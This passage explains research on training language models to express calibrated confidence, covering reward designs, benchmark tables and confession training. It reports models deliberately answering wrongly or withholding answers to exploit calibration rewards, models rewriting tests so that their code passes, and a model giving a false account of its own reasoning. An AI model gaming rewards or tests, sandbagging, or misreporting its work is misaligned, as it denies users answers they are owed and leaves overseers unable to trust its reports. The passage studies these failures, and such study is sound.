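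Numbers express probability more precisely than words, which people interpret differently. David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. People took phrases such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and they came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also gave the number. Numbers may also reduce trust less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues found in experiments published in 2020 that readers trusted a statistic only slightly less when it came with a numerical range, but noticeably less when the text described the uncertainty in words. These experiments used reports written by people, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a number can sound absurd in conversation, as when someone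 says they are 1/365 certain of a birthday.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, calls for Claude to be calibrated. Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, admit when it is unsure or doesn't know, and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has.

This combines two standards. The first, basing certainty on evidence, concerns how well confidence matches the world. The second, expressing the confidence the model has, is close to faithful uncertainty. A model that sincerely and consistently named Sydney would meet the second standard but not the first. The constitution states an aim, so it isn't evidence that Claude achieves it. Fable's results suggest a gap remains, since it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right.

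In the first version of its Model Spec, a 2024 description of how its models should behave, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Yona and colleagues view hedged errors more favourably, as useful hypotheses. But even under OpenAI's ranking, a model should often hedge rather than abstain, because it doesn't know in advance whether its answer is wrong.

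Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −3 points. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

- p − 3(1 − p) if the model states it plainly
- 0.7p − 0.5(1 − p) if the model hedges
- 0 if the model abstains

The model does best by abstaining when p is below 42%, hedging between 42% and 89%, and answering plainly above 89%. If people often ignore the hedge, so that a hedged error loses 2 points, the model should abstain below 74%, hedge only between 74% and 77%, and answer plainly above 77%. The best policy therefore depends on the listener as well as on the model's signal. A hedge that suits a trivia player might be too risky for a patient choosing a dose.

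### Saying "I recall" or "I am inferring"

A degree of confidence doesn't tell a listener where an answer came from. Yona and colleagues think a single number is not enough, because a model may be unsure what the user meant or unsure of the fact. They suggest it should say "It depends on what you meant" in the first case and "I do not recall" in the second.

A model could also say whether it remembered an answer or worked it out, which would help people check it. Two answers could deserve the same confidence but need different checks. If the model writes "I recall that she was born in Vimmerby", a reader can look up the birthplace. If it writes "I am inferring from her name that she was born in Sweden", the reader can see that the inference might fail, for example if she was born elsewhere and her name came from Swedish grandparents.

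A label such as "I recall" might be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers was false, and a model trained to use the label might likewise learn when people say "I recall" and apply the phrase to any familiar subject. The label could then do harm, because listeners would probably trust a made-up answer more if it were presented as a memory.

Some labels are much safer because the user can check them. A model can label a claim as coming from a page it has just read or from something the user said earlier, and the user can check that source. If a model writes out the steps of an inference, the user can check whether they support the conclusion, even if the model reached it another way. For any other claim, the model could say that it has no source available, which is true whether it remembered the answer or made it up.

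Researchers could test the stronger labels by changing the question, as Saynova and colleagues did. If a model labels an answer as inferred from a name, the answer should stay the same for an invented person with a similar name. An answer it labels as recalled should stay the same when the question is reworded, but should depend on who the person is. A label that predicted these results would give users information that confidence alone does not.

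## Whether language models can be trained to state their uncertainty

Hedging helps only if the hedged answers are the ones likely to be wrong, and language models don't learn to hedge this way well from ordinary training. Researchers have therefore tried to train the skill directly, first by showing models examples of suitable confidence and later by rewarding them for it.

### Teaching GPT-3 to put a number on its answers

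Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence, such as "61%", after each answer to an arithmetic question. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at multiplication problems such as 2 × 3 × 7, so it couldn't find the right confidence by copying how sure people usually sound.

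The researchers needed a target confidence for each training example. They sorted the questions into narrow types, for example by the number of digits, and asked GPT-3 a hundred questions of each type. The share it got right became the target for every question of that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of two-digit multiplications right, its target for 10 × 10 would be 30%, even though that problem is easy.

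The 10,000 training examples covered only addition and subtraction, where GPT-3's typical accuracy was 21%. Lin and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on two new sets, one of multiplication and division and one of questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its typical accuracy on the questions with several right answers was 65%. They compared its stated confidence with three alternatives: the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability of the word "True" after training GPT-3 to judge its answers, and one constant confidence chosen to suit the training questions.

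| Source of confidence | Brier score, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

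The stated number was clearly best on the first set, but it was still too low because GPT-3 was trained on questions it usually got wrong. On multiplication and division, the stated number did no better than the constant by Brier score, and its calibration error was more than twice the constant's.

Lin and colleagues showed that GPT-3 wasn't just repeating its token probabilities, and that the size of the numbers in a question couldn't account for its confidence. With 50 examples in its prompt and no further training, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as with 10,000 training examples, which suggests that it mostly learned from the examples how to report something it could already estimate. But the training targets contained no information about individual answers, so GPT-3 could have done well in training by recognising which types of question it found hard.

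### How ordinary training makes models overconfident

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice exam questions, the calibration error of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

Many companies now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a right answer the model was sure of, as it does on the tests that reward guessing.

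Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how this affects stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions the researchers had left out one or both of the necessary ones.

Ordinary training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.37, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that was wrong 37% of the time and always gave its confidence as 100% would get the same three scores.

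However, the model had been even more overconfident before training, with a calibration error of 0.53. On HotpotQA the error shrank because the model stayed nearly certain but was right more often. Training worsened calibration on six other sets of questions, where the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counts. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer and states a confidence c. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

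reward = z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score of that one answer. Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. If it states 0.4, it gets 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 when it is right and −0.4² = −0.16 when it is wrong. The average is 0.4 × 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.16.

| Stated confidence | Average reward for correctness alone | Average reward with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
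| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

If the reward depends only on correctness, the confidence the model states has no effect on it. With the calibration term, an answer that has probability p of being right and is given with confidence c receives an average reward of p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, and that maximum, p², increases with p. The reward therefore favors choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability accurately.

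Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training and with several ways of adding confidence estimates afterwards. One of these trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to predict, from the question, the reasoning and the answer, whether the answer was right.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | New tasks: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
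| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary training, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the new tasks, it halved the untrained model's calibration error. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

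On HotpotQA, the model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method in the table, although its stated confidence didn't separate them at all. After ordinary training, the model therefore contained useful information about whether its answers were right that its stated confidence didn't convey.

RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. A model with the same accuracy as RLCR that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence to the right general level, and a smaller part came from assigning less confidence to the answers more likely to be wrong.

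The researchers also tried first training the mathematics model on 500 discussions of uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This produced the best calibration, but accuracy on new tasks dropped sharply, perhaps because the model lost other skills.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Under RLCR's reward, a model can always score 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. It has no reason to do this, because an honest attempt scores p² on average, where p is its chance of being correct. Under some other rewards, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

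The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. If it replaces the squared difference, a right answer earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one ln(1 − c). An honest attempt with a 40% chance of success then earns

0.4 × (1 + ln 0.4) + 0.6 × ln 0.6 = −0.27

on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0. The penalty for a confident error has no limit, so it can outweigh the single point for being right.

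Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when a model earns more reward by failing on purpose than by making an honest attempt. With the logarithmic score, this happens whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Limiting the penalty doesn't always prevent this, because doubling the squared penalty in RLCR's reward still favors deliberate failure when the chance is below 50%. An unlimited penalty can also be safe if the rest of the reward compensates. In one of their designs, a right answer earns c, the model's stated confidence, and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). An honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right then earns about 0.09 on average, while deliberate failure earns at most 0.

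They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, and measured its accuracy on questions of different difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with squared penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

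With the doubled penalty, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as would be expected if it gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. On a set of difficult mathematics problems called DeepMath, both exploitable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. When Tan and colleagues removed the reward for correctness and kept only the calibration score, the model got fewer than one question in a thousand right on every set, since a model can most reliably be calibrated by always answering wrongly and reporting that it is wrong.

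Late in training, some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A user might welcome that reply, and a reward that favors it when the model's chance of being correct is below 50% works much like a rule to abstain below 50%. But a developer who chose the logarithmic score for its mathematical properties would unintentionally set that threshold at 65%, and the model would withhold many answers it could have given.

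The theory doesn't predict all the results. On an easier mathematics set, the exploitable rewards lowered accuracy by at most about six percentage points, even on problems that the model solved only a third of the time. Training with one of the supposedly safe rewards, c + ln(1 − c), reduced accuracy on DeepMath by between 30% and 43%. Tan and colleagues leave open when exactly a model will learn to fail for a higher reward.

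*Rewarding Doubt*, first released in 2025 by Paul Stangel, David Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses the logarithmic score with a capped penalty to train models to give calibrated confidence in their answers to factual questions. It treats accuracy as secondary. Stangel and colleagues found much better calibration, including on kinds of questions that had not appeared in training. Tan and colleagues found that a logarithmic penalty with about a fifth of the usual weight left accuracy intact, so using a logarithmic penalty doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

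### Training for every penalty at once

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested Kalai and colleagues' proposal of telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer on Qwen3-4B. For each training problem, they picked a confidence threshold t at random, stated the matching penalty in the prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. In this preliminary experiment, the model hardly adjusted to t and declined too many problems even when there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

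They had more success when the model stated a confidence c and a simple rule compared it with t afterwards. To train this, they averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They first rescaled it so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 2t − 1. The model answers when t is below c and abstains otherwise, so the average is

- c + (c − c²) = 2c − c² for a right answer
- −c + (c − c²) = −c² for a wrong answer

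These are the rewards that RLCR gives. A model that learns to state calibrated confidence can therefore handle any penalty a user chooses, without learning a separate policy for each.

Wu and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics. They tested it on 100 very hard competition problems, and then on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts.

| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
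|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B after calibration training | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On mathematics problems, the small model became much better than GPT-5 at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer. The training did not reduce its accuracy. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the same model reached 36.1% accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.56.

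The SimpleQA results are harder to interpret. The trained model got only 6% of the questions right, and its calibration error of 0.46 implies that its stated confidence averaged about 50%. A constant confidence of 5% would have given a far smaller error. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge, and point out that their model's calibration error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence of transfer, because lowering all confidence by the same amount wouldn't change AUROC.

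They also trained the model to give a separate confidence for each step of a solution, which might help with answers that mix stored and invented details. They had labels only for the final answer, so they had to combine the steps' confidences into one. Multiplying them lets the model express doubt by lowering every step's confidence slightly, even if only one step is doubtful. Ten steps at 80% each give 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead rewards the model for identifying its weakest step. Training with the lowest confidence separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training. GPT-5 judged which steps were right, so some of its mistakes will have affected these figures.

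### How well the training transfers

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared the main methods under the same conditions and added their own. In RL-ARC, the model states one confidence in its answer and another, r, in its reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty. For a right answer, the penalty grows with the difference between the two confidences, and for a wrong one, it grows with r:

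- right answer: λ₁(c − r)²
- wrong answer: λ₂r²

Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics. On familiar kinds of problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 66.6% with ordinary training, 66.0% with RLCR and 66.1% with RL-ARC. Its calibration errors were 0.32, 0.16 and 0.15 respectively, and its AUROC values were 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83. Calibration training helped on practised tasks. Lee and Lee then tested the same models on general reasoning and factual questions.

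| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Behavioural calibration | 47.0% | 0.51 | 0.22 | 51.4% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

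RL-ARC cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error by two-thirds but raised its AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.54. As with people who receive feedback, the model's overall level of confidence improved much more than its ability to tell which answers were likely to be wrong. Its Brier score on these tasks was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence every time. Qwen3-8B did somewhat better, scoring 0.23.

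RL-ARC's reward may explain part of the drop in confidence, because its extra penalties give the model an incentive to understate its confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 40% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 32%. Understating helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would hurt one that was already calibrated. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, calibration error fell a little further, to 0.15, and AUROC fell slightly, to 0.53.

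Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA, much as Damani and colleagues had done. They got an AUROC of 0.57 on new tasks, compared with 0.68 for Damani and colleagues. The two experiments used different sets of new tasks, so both figures could be right. Still, a gap this large between similar experiments makes RLCR's best result on new tasks a weak basis for predicting how it will do elsewhere.

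### Training for faithful wording

The rewards described so far depend on how well a model's stated confidence matches whether its answer is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models for faithful uncertainty, which means that the confidence a model states matches how consistently it would give the same answer.

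In the first of the method's two stages, the model learns to attach a confidence score to each sentence it writes. It produces a group of responses to every training question, and the researchers compare each sentence's score with how often the other responses agree with that sentence. Training reinforces the responses that earn more than the group's average reward. Part of the reward depends on accuracy, so the model can't succeed by writing nonsense with scores that match the level of agreement.

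The researchers also ask the model to predict how faithful its scores are. If F is the share of sentences with a faithful score and P is the model's prediction of that share, they calculate

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

and multiply the reinforcement for faithfulness by 1 + Z in the responses that were more faithful than average. Suppose three of four sentences have faithful scores, so F is 0.75. A model that predicted 0.5 gets a Z of 0.94, and one that predicted 0 gets 0.44. Training then strengthens the first response more, even if the two were equally faithful.

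In the second stage, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the response, turning each score into a suitable hedge. A company could change the style of the hedges without repeating the training.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on PopQA and nine other question sets. They used a revised version of the averaged faithfulness score, on which 1 is perfect.

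| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Prompt about metacognition | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Training on hedged examples | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning for faithfulness | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With the model's predictions added | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
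| After rewriting as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Prompting alone helped a little and lowered accuracy by three or four points. Even with such a prompt, GPT-5 scored only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. On the older version of the score, the trained models also exceeded the 0.75 that uniform hedging would give, and their stated confidence rose with their intrinsic confidence, so they weren't hedging everything.

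Qwen's gains transferred better when its training included the predictions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its faithfulness on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered its average across all ten sets. With the predictions, it scored at least 0.82 on every set. Liu and colleagues think that learning to judge its own performance helps a model improve, though they note that this is only one kind of metacognition.

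However, Llama's intrinsic confidence was less accurate after training that included the predictions than after ordinary reinforcement learning, with a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20.

Training is difficult partly because it changes a model's answers as well as the uncertainty it reports. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) note in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that training for a single right answer often leaves a model repeating its most likely answer and suppresses plausible alternatives. Methods such as semantic entropy then have less disagreement to detect. They trained Qwen3-8B to list several answers at once, with a confidence for each. On a medical test where several diagnoses could be right, a list of three contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when they asked an RLCR-trained model three times. But the accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%.

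### Confessions

A developer can also ask for honesty in a separate step. In 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer. In it, the model reports which instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed them and anything it was unsure about. Another model grades the confession for honesty.

The reward for the confession depends only on this judgement and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that has cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. The researchers expected models to confess honestly because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent cover story.

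Researchers trained a language model to confess when it misbehaved, then tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in how a program was graded. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. But it had often confessed before this training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

As Yona and colleagues point out, confession training did not help with hallucinations. When a model rewrites a test so that its program passes, the evidence is in the conversation, where the model can read it, but when it gives a wrong date of birth, the text contains no sign of the error. Removing the incentive to lie helps only if the model can tell it has something to confess, so this result counts against the idea that in most hallucinations the model knows it is unsure and hides it. The result is not conclusive, because a model may carry a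 signal of uncertainty that the training didn't teach it to use.

### Reading a signal or recognising hard questions

A model's stated confidence might become more accurate because the model learns to detect whether it knows a particular answer, or because it learns which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. Several of these experiments can't distinguish the two. Lin and colleagues set their confidence targets by question type, so a model could learn to match them by recognizing the type. In the HotpotQA experiments, anyone who read the paragraphs could notice that the necessary one was missing and lower their confidence.

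Recognizing hard questions doesn't explain the transfer from mathematics to SimpleQA as easily. Wu and colleagues' model was not trained on which factual topics it gets wrong, yet its confidence became better at separating correct factual answers from incorrect ones. It may have learned to use a general signal of doubt. It may also have learned to notice doubts in its own written reasoning, such as a change of mind, which an observer could also see.

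Two comparisons between models and outside observers give conflicting hints about whether models have privileged access to their own uncertainty. On new tasks, RLCR separated right answers from wrong ones better than the separate classifier did, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. This could be a sign of privileged access, but the classifier was judging a different model's answers. In the mathematics experiment by Wu and colleagues, a second network had learned during ordinary training to predict, from the text so far, whether the model would succeed. On the hardest problems its predictions had an AUROC of 0.88, almost as good as the 0.90 of the model that stated its own confidence, which suggests that much of the useful information was in the text.

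On balance, the evidence suggests that training mostly teaches models how confident to be on a given kind of task, and adds some ability to pick out individual errors on the kinds of task they were trained on. The models in these experiments with calibration rewards had at most 8 billion weights, and larger models may contain a clearer signal of whether an answer is right, which training could use.

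A better test would control what the model knows. Researchers could invent 1,000 people and train a model on texts that give the birthplaces of a randomly chosen half and the occupations of the other half. They would then train it to state its confidence using questions on unrelated subjects, and ask it for the birthplace and occupation of all 1,000 people. All the names would be equally familiar, and birthplaces would be no harder for one half than for the other. A model that had learned only to recognise hard questions or unfamiliar names would therefore be equally confident about the facts in its training texts and the facts left out, while a model that could use a signal tied to the particular fact would be more confident about those in the texts. The model would have to state its confidence before writing out any reasoning, so that it couldn't base its confidence on what it had written.
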